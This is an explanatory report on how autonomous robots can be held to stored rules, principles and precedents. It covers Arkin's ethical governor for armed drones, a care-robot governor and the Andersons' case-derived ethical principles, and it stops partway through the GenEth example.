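# Constraining autonomous robots with precedents and stored rules

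## How a robot can be held to rules or to past decisions

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and chooses physical actions without a person approving each one. Driverless cars, some care robots and some armed drones are examples. The people who build and deploy these machines have therefore looked for ways to set limits beforehand. Here, a constraint is an explicit condition that a robot's action must meet, kept separate from the goal the robot pursues. For example, a robot with the goal of delivering medicine by noon might have the constraint that it must never enter a bedroom uninvited, even when the medicine is late.

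Suppose a care robot works in the home of an elderly woman who lives alone, and it has stored a rule that seems sensible: do not enter her bedroom uninvited. One evening the robot is in the corridor when its microphones pick up a heavy thud from behind the closed bedroom door, and nobody has invited it in. What it should do next depends a good deal on the kind of constraint its designers gave it.

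### Sensing, choosing and acting

A robot repeatedly senses, chooses an action and acts, and each action changes what it senses next. Sensing includes a step called grounding, in which software turns raw data (here, a sound) into a fact that a rule can refer to, such as "the resident has probably fallen". The planner then uses that fact to search for a sequence of actions that leads to the robot's goal. There are usually several layers between a plan and a movement. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes the standard arrangement, in which the top layer sets a goal such as delivering a package, the middle layer turns it into tasks such as picking up an object, and the bottom layer turns those into movements of an arm.

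A constraint can enter this loop in three places. One is the design of the behaviour, where engineers train or program the robot so that it tends to stay out of bedrooms. This does not guarantee that it always will, and *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) states that no training process will cover every situation a robot may meet. A limit blended into a training reward is also hard to inspect afterwards, which is presumably why *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, lists explicit constraints among its requirements for planning, rather than constraints hidden in the reward.

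A rule can also be applied during the planner's search, where the planner throws out any plan that takes the robot through the bedroom door. It matters whether the planner treats the limit as a condition that a plan must meet or as a penalty that other gains can outweigh. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) built both versions in *Moral Rebel Agents*, using a simulated rescue vehicle that moves around a grid and is supposed to avoid hazard zones. In one version, the vehicle gains 100 points for each victim rescued and loses 100 for each one dead, with further deductions for time and exposure to hazards. It will drive through a hazard zone if the expected gain is large enough. Another version compares the result of its next step with the results of the other steps open to it, and switches whenever an alternative is better by the norm of avoiding hazards, regardless of points. This is still softer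 than a flat ban, because the vehicle carries on with its original step, even into a hazard, when no better alternative exists.

The last place to apply a constraint is a final check before the motors move. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a separate monitor that can restrict or stop commands as they reach the robot. The ethical governor, which blocks or changes proposed actions that break a constraint, also belongs here. With such a check, nobody has to trust the planner. *From bits to atoms* points out that a planner can pick an unsafe action even when perception is correct, for instance by chaining together subgoals that each look reasonable but jointly break a constraint. The drawback is that a veto comes late, so a robot that halts at the bedroom door still has to work out how to get help.

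Designers can use all three, and probably should. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), which sorts safety methods for robot arms along similar lines, adds that the layers have to be compatible. A constraint in the plan does little good if the software that proposes movements cannot represent it.

### Prohibition, obligation and permission

A prohibition rules an action out, an obligation requires it, and a permission leaves the robot free to take it. Deontic logic, the logic of norms, can define prohibition and permission in terms of obligation. If O(a) means "action a is obligatory", then a is forbidden when O(not-a) holds and permitted otherwise. On this definition, permitted actions include obligatory ones as well as those that are neither obligatory nor forbidden.

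Engineers use these equivalences. In *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2023) gave a simulated care robot the rule that it is "not permissible to not move away" when told to move away, which is an obligation written as a double negative.

Prohibitions alone are not enough, because a robot can usually satisfy any number of them by standing still, which may be the worst thing it can do after someone falls. Ramanayake and Nallur simulated a case similar to the bedroom one. In their simulation, the resident tells the robot not to follow her into the bathroom, where she normally spends about ten minutes. In one run she never came out, and the robot that only followed its rules stayed outside because nobody had written an obligation to check on her after some length of time.

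Real codes of conduct also contain permissions, which are easier to overlook. In *Normative Reasoning for AI*, a seminar report by Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues (2023), the computer scientist Louise Dennis notes that the UK Highway Code lets people drive at night with headlights off in well-lit areas, which they might otherwise think wrong. The code also separates what drivers legally "must" do from what they "should" do, and a driverless car would need to keep track of both.

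### What a rule, a principle and a precedent would require

A stored rule is a constraint that people write and place in the robot's memory before it acts. Under a rule against entering a bedroom uninvited, the robot stays in the corridor, but it may call through the door or ring a carer. If its designers also stored an obligation to go to the resident after a fall, the two rules conflict, and someone must have decided in advance which takes priority. One solution is a defeasible rule, which holds unless a stronger rule or an exception applies. For example, the robot must not enter uninvited unless the resident may be hurt and does not answer.

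Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, propose a procedure for writing rules of this sort. In their example, a robot that helps people dress starts with the rule that it should open the curtains when the user tells it to. They then ask users, carers, lawyers and others what could go wrong. The user might be undressed, and opening the curtains would then violate her privacy, so the group looks for an exception and checks the revised rule for further problems. The process stops when nobody raises another concern. There may still be exceptions that nobody thought of, and Townsend and colleagues accept that specifying a principle is never complete.

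In this report, a principle is a way of weighing several duties against one another. Townsend and colleagues use the word for the duties themselves, such as respect for autonomy or the avoidance of harm. The idea owes much to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who listed seven basic duties, including keeping faith, doing good and not doing harm, and gave them no fixed ranking. In the corridor, privacy and autonomy are reasons to stay out, and preventing harm is a reason to go in. A thud followed by a groan would tip the balance towards entering. If the resident is humming a minute later, the robot should stay where it is.

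Choosing the weights is hard. Ramanayake and Nallur's second robot, which added up scores for the resident's autonomy and well-being with equal weight, along with a score for its own battery, went in after her only after a long wait, during which she might have died. More weight on well-being would have sent it in sooner, but also more often when nothing was wrong. Asking people does not produce a single set of weights either, because their priorities depend on the situation. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (2025) reports that residents, caregivers, therapists and relatives agreed that a resident's autonomy should come before care in decisions such as whether to attend a therapy session. Safety came first where staff might be unable to find a resident afterwards.

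A precedent is a past situation together with the decision made in it and, in some models, the reason given. A system's case base is the collection of precedents it consults. Suppose that last month the robot heard a fall in the bathroom, called out twice, got no reply and rang the resident's daughter, who told it to go in because her mother wasn't answering. If that decision is binding, the robot should also enter when there is silence behind the bedroom door, even though no rule about bedrooms mentions falls. The precedent doesn't bind the robot if the new situation differs in a way that matters, for example if a nurse is already in the room.

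Systems can also use past cases more loosely, by looking for similar ones. Ramanayake and Nallur's third robot kept the written rules but compared each situation with the three nearest cases in a store that an experienced care practitioner had checked. It favoured bending a rule only if both the stored opinion and its own value settings (well-being 9 out of 10, autonomy 3) supported doing so. When the resident failed to come out, this robot went in at around fifteen minutes, much sooner than the one that added up scores. It also went in when she was fine but took twenty minutes, intruding unnecessarily. The results illustrate a trade-off between privacy and safety, because the robot that respected her privacy in the harmless case was also the one that left her on the floor. The simulation used a 13-by-13 grid and scoring formulas invented for it, so it is weak evidence about real homes.

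### Words with unclear limits

The words "uninvited" and "enter" are both ambiguous. A cry for help might count as an invitation, and so might a groan, or a request the resident made that morning to "look in on me tonight". If the robot pushes the door open a few centimetres and points a camera through the gap, it is unclear whether it has entered.

Philosophers of law call terms such as "near" and "harm" open-textured, meaning that their limits are unclear and new borderline cases keep arising. The Highway Code's instruction to be considerate to other road users is open-textured too. The standard example comes from a lecture that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart published in 1958, quoted on Harvard's *legal theory* pages. A rule forbidding vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy automobiles. He concluded that a general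 word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases".

Lon Fuller disagreed with Hart. Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller offered a counterexample meant to show that a rule's language alone never settles a case. This disagreement has practical consequences for a robot's designer. If Hart is right, the robot can apply a stored rule unaided in the rule's core cases, and the design effort should go into the fringe. If Fuller is right, the robot needs some grasp of the rule's purpose even when the wording looks easy to apply. The example of the fall seems to support Fuller. The resident has said nothing, so by any ordinary reading the robot is uninvited, yet many people would want it to go in.

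*How Should AI Interpret Rules* (2021) judged that AI could not yet do the reasoning needed to narrow down open-textured terms. Language models have since made it possible to at least try having a machine interpret such terms.

Common-law courts, such as those of England and the United States, use a much older method. A court decides a dispute and gives a reason, and later courts have to respect that decision. If a later case differs in an important way, the court may "distinguish" it by narrowing the rule from the earlier case. On the usual account, the court may only add conditions to the rule, and the revised rule must still give the original result in the earlier cases that relied on it.

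In the corridor example, someone might decide after an incident that a cry for help counts as an invitation. If the next cry comes from the television, the person reviewing that incident may add "unless the sound comes from a broadcast", but may not declare that only the words "come in" count, because that would reverse the first decision. "Uninvited" becomes more definite with each case, and nobody has to write a full definition. However, the robot outside the door may have only seconds to deal with a new kind of case, whereas a court can take months.

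### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid methods

Researchers usually sort methods for building ethical machines into three groups, a division from Allen, Smit and Wallach's *Artificial Morality* (2005). In top-down methods, people translate existing knowledge, such as a moral theory or a legal code, into instructions. In bottom-up methods, the machine learns from examples or feedback. Hybrid methods combine the two. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer et al. (2020) describe top-down systems as predictable but warn that the translation can lose information, and that bottom-up systems can learn the wrong rule or fail on cases unlike their training data. Most of the systems they surveyed were top-down, and a little under a quarter were hybrid.

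In a small bottom-up experiment described in *What am I allowed to do here* (2020), a wheeled humanoid robot called Pepper asked a person in each new kind of room which of its actions were obligatory, forbidden or permissible. It stored each answer with a measure of uncertainty that later answers could adjust. Delphi, a language model, learned on a much larger scale, from 1.7 million human moral judgements, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026).

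The three labels are common enough that a reader should know them, but they fit precedent poorly. Tolmeijer et al. list reasoning from cases among the top-down techniques. Ramanayake and Nallur describe their stored expert cases as bottom-up knowledge. In the seminar report by Ciabattoni and colleagues, the philosopher Ilaria Canavotto presents work with John Horty and Eric Pacuit on precedents for a robot childminder, and calls it hybrid. Each choice is defensible, because the labels describe where a machine's norms came from, and a past decision is both an example and an act of authority. The labels don't indicate how firmly a norm binds the robot once it is built in.

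Some researchers want people to write the rules in advance and an ethical governor to enforce them. Others would derive a principle from cases on which ethicists agree, and still others would have past decisions bind the robot directly. Horty's reason model makes this last idea precise by treating each precedent as a ranking of the reasons involved. A newer proposal is to write the rules in ordinary language and have a language model apply them. Opponents of autonomous weapons hold that decisions about the use of force should stay with people. These camps disagree about what the robot should do when no rule or case fits, how much errors in perception and translation undermine a sound rule, what tests and proofs can establish about a constrained robot, and who is accountable for the harm it causes.

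## Writing the rules in advance: the ethical governor

In 2006 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed to the US Army Research Office that the international laws of war, including those protecting civilians, be built into the software of armed robots. He received $300,000 over three years, far less than any of his earlier Defense Department grants, according to *Ethical Robots* in Communications of the ACM. He published a long design report in 2007, and by 2009 his group had a working prototype of the design's central part, the ethical governor. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) says that researchers generally credit the governor as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine.

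The full design has three other ethical parts. One puts constraints inside the robot's individual behaviours, so that fewer bad proposals reach the governor. Another, the ethical adaptor, restricts the robot after it has done harm. The third, an advisor program, makes operators accept responsibility before a mission.

### A second opinion before firing

The governor makes the final check before the robot acts. Arkin's group described it as a deliberate bottleneck that forces a second opinion before any lethal action. It is named after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines running within safe limits. In the group's demonstrations, the controller, which chooses the robot's actions, proposed attacking every enemy target it identified, so the governor was the only safeguard.

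The formal aim is short. Let E be the set of lethal responses that are permissible in the present situation. Given a proposed lethal response r, the governor's output is:

G(r) = r if r is in E, and the null response otherwise.

The null response means that the robot does not fire. In the prototype, the robot then went back to its mission. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (2012), Arkin, Ulam and Wagner restated the design and added that the governor could substitute an acceptable alternative. Whenever the governor intervenes, it notifies the planning software, which can look for another plan, and reports the constraint involved to the operator.

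On this definition, doing nothing is always permissible. That suits an armed drone much better than the care robot outside the bedroom door, because a drone that holds its fire usually leaves the people below no worse off, although soldiers relying on it for cover might be. The governor also checks only lethal responses, so it would not stop the drone from doing other kinds of harm, such as flying into something.

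### What a stored constraint contains

Each constraint is a record with seven fields: its type (prohibition or obligation), its origin, whether it is active, a brief description, a full description, a class that determines the order of checking, and a logical form. The software evaluates the logical form. The descriptions and the origin help an operator find out why the robot did or did not fire.

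The group's standard example is a prohibition that comes from the laws of war. Its full description bans attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science. Its logical form is:

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

"Discriminated" here means that the system has identified the target as legitimate with enough confidence. If both parts are true, the robot may not fire. The text protects the building, while the logical form is slightly more cautious and forbids firing at anything near it. Somebody also had to decide what distance counts as near and which places count as landmarks.

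The system keeps its constraints in two stores. Long-term memory holds the laws of war, which stay the same from one mission to the next, and changing them requires two people's permission. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement, a military force's orders on when and how force may be used in a particular mission. The laws of war contain only prohibitions, while the rules of engagement contain the obligations to attack and further prohibitions, such as a ban on firing outside the mission area. A commander can therefore add a new obligation for tomorrow's mission, but it cannot outweigh a prohibition, which only a deliberate human override can set aside.

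The governor's logic is simple. Arkin and his colleagues did not need full deontic logic, because the laws of war and the rules of engagement state fairly clearly which actions they forbid or require. They thought deontic logic was better suited to healthcare, where the reasoning has to go deeper.

### From sensor data to permission

The robot's sensing software first assigns each possible target a category, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a measure of certainty. People set the required level of certainty before the mission. If the certainty for a target is below that level, the robot may not attack, though it can move to get a better look.

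In the next step, grounding, an evidence generator combines the sensor data with information about the mission and the proposed action to produce true-or-false statements, such as "the target is within a designated kill zone" (an area where the orders allow attacks) or "the target is close to a medical facility". It posts these statements on a blackboard, a shared store that the reasoning software reads. The system recomputes every statement each time the controller proposes an action, so an earlier permission does not carry over.

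The reasoning software then retrieves the active constraints and tests the prohibitions. If even one applies, the governor suppresses the attack. If none applies, the software tests the obligations, and at least one of them must hold. Writing F for the active prohibitions and O for the active obligations, the test is:

(no member of F applies) AND (at least one member of O applies)

The second half of this test requires that some order call for the attack. This departs from the usual definition of permission, under which an act is allowed if nothing prohibits it. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan insist in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that "permissibility alone is inadequate" for lethal force, because orders that spell out the targets make it easier to establish who is responsible for an attack.

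The test also determines what happens when the rules omit a case. If a kind of target appears that nobody listed, no obligation covers it, so the robot holds its fire. A missing prohibition is more dangerous. Suppose the orders require attacks on enemy convoys, and nobody wrote a rule about convoys carrying prisoners. The obligation holds and no prohibition applies, so the attack passes this stage.

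A separate branch covers people who can no longer fight. If a target the robot has already identified surrenders or is wounded, the system reclassifies that person as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.

### How much harm to civilians is too much

An attack that passes both tests still has to be proportionate, meaning that the harm to civilians must not be excessive relative to the military gain. Under the traditional principle of double effect, an attacker may cause civilian deaths that are foreseen but not intended, as long as they are proportionate. Arkin's group adopted the political philosopher Michael Walzer's stricter version, double intention, which also requires the attacker to try to reduce those deaths.

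The prototype does this by searching through the available ways of carrying out the attack. It discards any that would break a prohibition, estimates the casualties and damage from the rest, and keeps the least harmful. If the harm would still be too great, it repeats the search with a less powerful weapon, and if it has no weapons left to try, it withholds fire.

A table determines what "too great" means. A person rates the military necessity of the target from 1 to 5, and the table gives the highest level of collateral damage that the governor allows. This is none at level 1, low at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. Raising a target's rating from 4 to 5 therefore removes the limit, although raising it from 3 to 4 has no effect. The group described the entries as purely hypothetical, so they are not recommendations for armies. Some table of this kind is still necessary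 because the laws of war do not include numbers, and whoever fills it in determines much of what the robot will do.

### The cemetery and the convoy

The group tested the governor in MissionLab, its own simulation software. A simulated drone flew along a set path with orders to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two kill zones.

In one scenario, which Arkin and colleagues based loosely on a real event, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The controller proposes to attack. The evidence generator records that the target is identified, is a gathering of soldiers, is inside the kill zone and is close to the cemetery, which the system classes as a cultural landmark. The prohibition on attacks near cultural property applies, so the governor suppresses the attack, and the commander learns which constraint was responsible.

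Many people would agree with that result, though perhaps not for the reason the system used. The rule protects the cemetery, whether or not a funeral is taking place there. If the soldiers had held the same funeral in an open field, this prohibition would not have applied, and only the proportionality calculation would have protected any civilian mourners.

In the harder convoy scenario, the drone finds enemy vehicles in the second kill zone, with a hospital close by to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out attacking the convoy itself, and an obligation to engage enemy convoys applies, so the governor moves on to the search. It rejects options that would damage the hospital, because the laws of war forbid that outright, and options that would damage the apartment building, because too many people would die for a target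 of this importance. Eventually it finds an option that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. The governor permits the attack because no available option removes all risk to civilians and the table allows limited harm.

The hospital and the apartment building both survive, but the hospital is better protected because no military gain can outweigh the prohibition that covers it. Only the table protects the residents of the apartment building, and at level 5 it would no longer do so.

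The rating also matters for the taxi. The group's account rates the military necessity of targets on this mission at 2 out of 5, which it calls relatively low, but describes it as moderate in discussing the convoy. Raising the rating by one level would raise the tolerated damage from low to medium. The search covered only different ways of attacking immediately. It did not include waiting for the convoy to move away from the taxi, which a human commander might well have considered.

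### What the demonstration left out

These scenarios show that the software can apply its rules as written, but they provide very little evidence of how the governor would perform in a war. The damage estimates and the tolerance table used invented values. The group assumed that the robot could accurately identify its targets, and as Dennis and Fisher point out, the case studies supplied the relevant facts as part of the scenario, so the governor never had to recognize a cemetery from a camera image. In 2012 Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that identification of this quality was beyond the state of the art in most situations, although they expected machines to surpass people at it eventually.

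The group also reported no error rates. A useful trial would have run the governor through many varied situations, some with faulty sensor data, and counted how often it wrongly allowed or wrongly blocked an attack. The group instead published worked examples with videos. Arkin's (2009) final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, lists the tests as prototypes within MissionLab.

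Arkin acknowledged the system's limits. The 2007 report describes its first steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision", in a passage quoted in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008). He said in an interview, *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (Weng, 2017), that the system "was not intended to be fielded" and that nobody could capture all the laws of war in software. He wanted such robots used only in high-intensity wars between states, and only in narrow situations such as clearing a building or countering snipers. He advised against using them in counterinsurgency. These restrictions make the rules much easier to write, but they exclude a large share of recent wars.

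### Restricting the robot after a harmful act

The governor can approve an attack that turns out to be much worse than it had estimated. The ethical adaptor deals with this by keeping a running score that Arkin and colleagues call guilt, though they make clear that they do not mean the robot feels anything. They adapted the score from a psychological model by Smits and De Boeck of how likely a person is to feel guilty in a given situation.

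The score goes up when operators criticise the robot's conduct. It also goes up when the robot's own assessment after an attack finds more damage than the governor had predicted, by more than a set margin. The size of the increase is:

guilt = a × (b − θ)

Here θ is a threshold fixed for each robot at the start of the mission, and a is a scaling factor between 0 and 1 that gets smaller as the mission gets more important. The main part of b is a weighted sum of friendly casualties, civilian casualties, and the civilian casualties and building damage that exceeded what the target's military necessity allowed. Operators' criticism also adds to b.

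In the group's example, a robotic helicopter attacks a target after predicting no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings. Troops on the ground then discover that two civilians are dead, and the robot detects that a nearby building is badly damaged. The weights are 1 for each civilian casualty, 50 for each step by which civilian casualties exceeded the allowance and 25 for each step of excess building damage. With a scaling factor of 0.75, and with θ and the operators' term left out, the sum is:

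0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

This takes the score past the threshold for the robot's most destructive class of weapon, and the adaptor disables that class for the rest of the mission. The helicopter continues with its remaining weapons. Its next attack also kills more civilians than predicted, the score reaches the maximum of 100, and the adaptor disables every weapon, though the robot can still do reconnaissance. The score cannot fall during a mission, so only an operator's override or a review afterwards can restore the weapons.

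The group acknowledged that it chose the weights arbitrarily, but they make the score depend mostly on exceeding what was allowed and only slightly on the deaths themselves. The two deaths contribute 1.5 of the 57.75 points, and nearly all the rest comes from the excess. If every civilian death had stayed within the allowance, it would have taken 134 of them to reach 100, while a single friendly casualty, which has infinite weight, would have reached it at once. The group intended something like this, since it wanted guilt to arise only from unintended effects, but readers would probably expect "guilt" to mean something else.

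The adaptor also works only if somebody finds out about the harm. In the example, people on the ground found the bodies. A drone that attacks a remote place and misjudges the damage from the air would keep all its weapons. Because of the scaling factor, the same mistake also adds only half as much to the score on a high-priority mission as on a low-priority one.

The adaptor does not diagnose the mistake either. The design included a review after each mission that could turn the causes of guilt into new prohibitions, but the group had not built it by 2012. Arkin told Weng that he had deliberately kept machine learning out of the robot's conduct in the field because he feared it would start to generalise about what counts as a target. Disabling weapons is a crude response to an error, but it can only make the robot less destructive, and an operator can predict its effect exactly.

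In the project's online survey, which Arkin summarised for the Army, 49% of respondents thought that guilt would be beneficial in a military robot, 59% thought the same of sympathy, and 75% were against anger. The typical respondent was a man in his twenties or thirties with a positive attitude towards robots, so these figures do not represent the general public.

### A governor for patients and caregivers

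Arkin's laboratory later applied the governor to healthcare. Parkinson's disease can leave people with little control over their facial muscles, so a patient who is amused or upset may look blank. Caregivers misread the blank expression, which harms their relationship with the patient. In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin designed a robot that sits in on sessions between patients and caregivers and intervenes when someone's dignity is at risk.

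The military version of the governor checks what the robot itself proposes to do and either permits or forbids it. The care version monitors two people, does nothing as long as they get along, and chooses among several things to say or do when they don't. Shim and Arkin therefore replaced the constraints with if-then rules. The rules are stored in much the same form as the constraints, with a type, an origin and descriptions, but each has an extra field that triggers a response.

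There are six rules. Four are prohibitions, against yelling, foul language, interrupting and being too quiet. The other two are obligations, one for the patient to stay until the end of the session and one to keep everybody safe. Each rule comes with a way to detect a violation. For yelling, the robot measures the patient's average volume in the first few minutes, and the rule triggers if the patient's voice stays a set amount above that level for a set time. For interrupting, the robot checks for speech that overlaps with the caregiver's, but ignores remarks such as "uh-huh". A pressure sensor in the chair detects when the patient leaves, with a delay so that shifting position does not count.

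If a situation triggers several rules at once, the robot follows an order of priority based on expert advice, with safety first. It then responds with a sentence and a gesture. For example, it might say "Let's calm down now" to an angry patient and turn its head towards them. If the same violation keeps occurring, the robot drops the response that failed and tries another.

An expert in occupational therapy for Parkinson's reviewed the rules before anyone tried them on patients, and objected that some of the responses blamed the patient. Shim and Arkin changed those responses. The problem may have come from the rules' sources, since the origin fields of the three rules about anger cite, among other things, a manual on outpatient treatment for substance abuse, where firm warnings about behaviour may be more appropriate.

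All the rules except the safety rule also concern only the patient's conduct, which the paper does not discuss. Shouting sets off a response only when the patient does it, even though the rules were meant to protect the dignity of both patient and caregiver, and the trouble often starts when the caregiver misreads the patient.

Shim's *Intervening Ethical Governor* describes the next stage, in which the team ran the rules on a humanoid robot and recorded it intervening in acted sessions. The researchers showed the videos to people aged 60 or older and asked whether the robot's responses were appropriate. This is a sensible way to revise the rules, but it does not establish whether the robot improves patients' relationships with their caregivers. Testing that would require patients to live with the robot for a while.

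### The case for rules that people can read

Both of those problems with the care rules are easy to find because the rules fill only a page or two of plain statements. A therapist with no training in programming could object to a particular sentence, and the designers knew which line to change. If the team had trained a neural network on recordings of therapy sessions, it might have picked up the same bias against patients, but the therapist would have had no rules to read and could have come to suspect the bias only by watching the robot for long enough.

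This is the best argument for writing rules in advance, and it is stronger for weapons. Arkin and colleagues quote the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who wrote that when a machine stores its facts and rules as symbols, "we can always check the stored information" and correct it if necessary. In their design, before a mission, an operator has to read every obligation to use force and its justification, and accept each one by ticking a box. A lawyer could go through the same list and strike out any that were unlawful. Anybody can also read the tolerance table, see that level 5 permits high collateral damage, and argue that it shouldn't. A system that learned from past attacks would also trade civilian lives against military gain in some proportion, but nobody could look up what that proportion was.

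Readable rules also help investigators after a mistake. If the drone attacks the funeral after all, they can look up which statements were on the blackboard. If "close to a cultural landmark" was missing, the fault lies in perception or the map, but if it was there, the fault lies in the rule or the software that applies it. Dennis and Fisher recommend separating the part of an ethical machine that gathers evidence from the part that reasons about it, partly because engineers can then verify the reasoning on its own. They add that people will put up with a satnav that picks a strange route for no apparent reason, but are less likely to accept a machine that violates their privacy and can't explain why. *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, from Bioethics Today, likewise calls for transparent ethical guidance in care robots because people cannot follow the logic inside a neural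 network.

The argument has limits. The rules are transparent, but an operator can read the words "target discriminated" without learning how the software reached that judgement, and today that software would almost certainly be a neural network. Long lists of rules are also harder to check than short ones. Dennis and Fisher warn that people can make errors both in stating rules that match their values and in programming a stated set of rules, and they expect realistic sets to be complex.

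Arkin's group based the prohibitions on treaties that governments had negotiated at length. It had no comparable source for the tolerance table and the guilt weights, so it made up those numbers. People can read the numbers and challenge them, but they would still need a way to find better ones.

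## Deriving a principle from cases on which ethicists agree

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, have proposed a way to set a robot's moral priorities without inventing numerical weights for them. Ethicists who disagree about moral theory often agree about what someone should do in a particular case. A computer can search a collection of agreed cases for a principle that fits all of them, even if no ethicist has stated it. The robot then uses the principle to choose its actions, and anyone who wants a justification can trace a choice back to the cases from which the principle was derived.

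The Andersons call this case-supported principle-based behaviour. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) expect ethicists to reach a consensus on most of what robots will do, because people agree more readily about how machines should treat humans than about how humans should treat one another. This seems plausible for care robots, since a robot has few interests of its own to weigh against a patient's. Where ethicists disagree, the Andersons would not let a machine decide.

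### Turning duties into numbers

Ross left people to resolve conflicts between duties by intuition. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, object that this allows people to rationalise whatever they feel like doing. The team's first program, Jeremy, avoided conflicts by having only one duty, to produce the greatest net pleasure. For each person affected, it multiplied a pleasure score between −2 and 2 by a likelihood of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, and added the results. The arithmetic was easy, but such a theory can justify killing one person to save five, which most ethicists reject. The team therefore went back to having several duties and tried to derive a procedure for resolving conflicts between them from cases.

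In their scheme, every action gets a score on every duty. A positive score means that the action satisfies the duty, a negative score means that it violates it, and zero means that the duty is not involved. Suppose a patient refuses medicine, and a robot can either notify a nurse or leave the matter alone. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, score a similar example on two duties, minimising harm and respecting autonomy. Leaving the matter alone scores (−1, 1) and notifying someone scores (1, −1). If ethicists think notifying is better here, the program subtracts the worse action from the better one:

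(1, −1) − (−1, 1) = (2, −2)

The better action is two points ahead on harm and two points behind on autonomy. The program keeps only these duty differences and the verdict, so the patient's history and the time of day have no influence unless they affected a score.

A principle is a set of alternative clauses, and each clause is a list of lower bounds on the differences. Writing Δd for action A's score on duty d minus action B's, A is preferable to B if:

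(Δd₁ ≥ v₁₁ and … and Δdₙ ≥ v₁ₙ) or … or (Δd₁ ≥ vₘ₁ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₘₙ)

Action A has to meet every bound in at least one clause. A positive bound is the smallest improvement over action B that the clause requires, and a negative bound is the largest loss it allows. For example, a bound of −1 on autonomy means that A can be at most one point worse than B on autonomy.

### A patient who refuses treatment

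The team first tried the method in MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers on a single dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment that would help, and the worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

Each action is scored on three duties: avoiding harm, benefiting the patient, and respecting the patient's autonomy. The scores for avoiding harm run from −2, when an action will probably lead to severe harm that the worker could have prevented, to 2, when it will probably prevent severe harm. The scores for benefit have the same range and reflect the action's effect on the patient's quality of life. On autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores 2 if the worker believes that the decision is fully autonomous and 1 if not. For a decision to be fully autonomous, the patient must understand the situation, be under no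 outside pressure, and not be acting out of something like pain or an irrational fear.

In one of the training cases, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection. Without it he will probably die, but his religion has long forbidden him to take medicine. If the cure also counts as a large improvement in his quality of life, the scores are:

| | Avoiding harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
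|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Try again | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Difference (accept minus try again) | −4 | −4 | 3 |

The ethicists judge that the worker should accept the refusal, because a competent adult should control what happens to his own body. The program therefore needs a principle under which a gain of 3 on autonomy outweighs a loss of 4 on each of the other two duties.

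The scales allow 18 different cases, from three levels of harm at stake, three levels of benefit and two levels of autonomy. Anderson and colleagues needed only four of them to train a principle that also covered the other 14. In words, the worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to any preventable harm or a severe loss of benefit. Written as lower bounds, trying again is preferable if:

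(Δharm avoided ≥ 1 and Δautonomy ≥ −2) or (Δbenefit ≥ 3 and Δautonomy ≥ −2)

When a refusal is fully autonomous, trying again is three points worse on autonomy, so neither clause can apply. If the same patient had refused the antibiotic because of a false rumour about its safety, the difference would be only two points, and the worker should try again. The principle recommends trying again in seven of the 18 cases and accepting the refusal in the other 11.

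Giving each duty a weight and adding up the scores cannot reproduce these verdicts, whatever the weights. In one kind of case, a patient's refusal is not fully autonomous, and accepting it would lead to slight harm, with no benefit at stake. Trying again is then two points better on harm and two points worse on autonomy. The principle favours trying again, so a point of harm must weigh more than a point of autonomy. In the religious patient's case, trying again is four points better on harm and three points worse on autonomy, so the same weights would require the worker to keep pressing him, contrary to the ethicists' verdict. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *MedEthEx*, proved formally that linear weights are not enough. If the ethicists are right about such cases, a care robot that adds up well-being and autonomy, as one of Ramanayake and Nallur's did, will get some of them wrong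 however its designers set the weights.

### How the program finds the bounds

The learning technique is inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. Each agreed case supplies a positive example, which is the better action minus the worse one, and a negative example, which is the worse minus the better. The finished principle must cover every positive example and no negative one.

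The Andersons later built GenEth, a general version that an ethicist can use for any type of dilemma. They demonstrate it on a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. The ethicist thinks the car should not interfere. The positive example is (0, 0, 2) and the negative one is (0, 0, −2), where the three numbers are for preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy, respectively.

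GenEth starts with the lowest possible bounds, (−2, −2, −2), which cover both examples, and raises them until they no longer cover the negative example. Raising the bound on autonomy to −1 is enough. At this stage, the principle is that an action is preferable unless it is much worse for the driver's autonomy.

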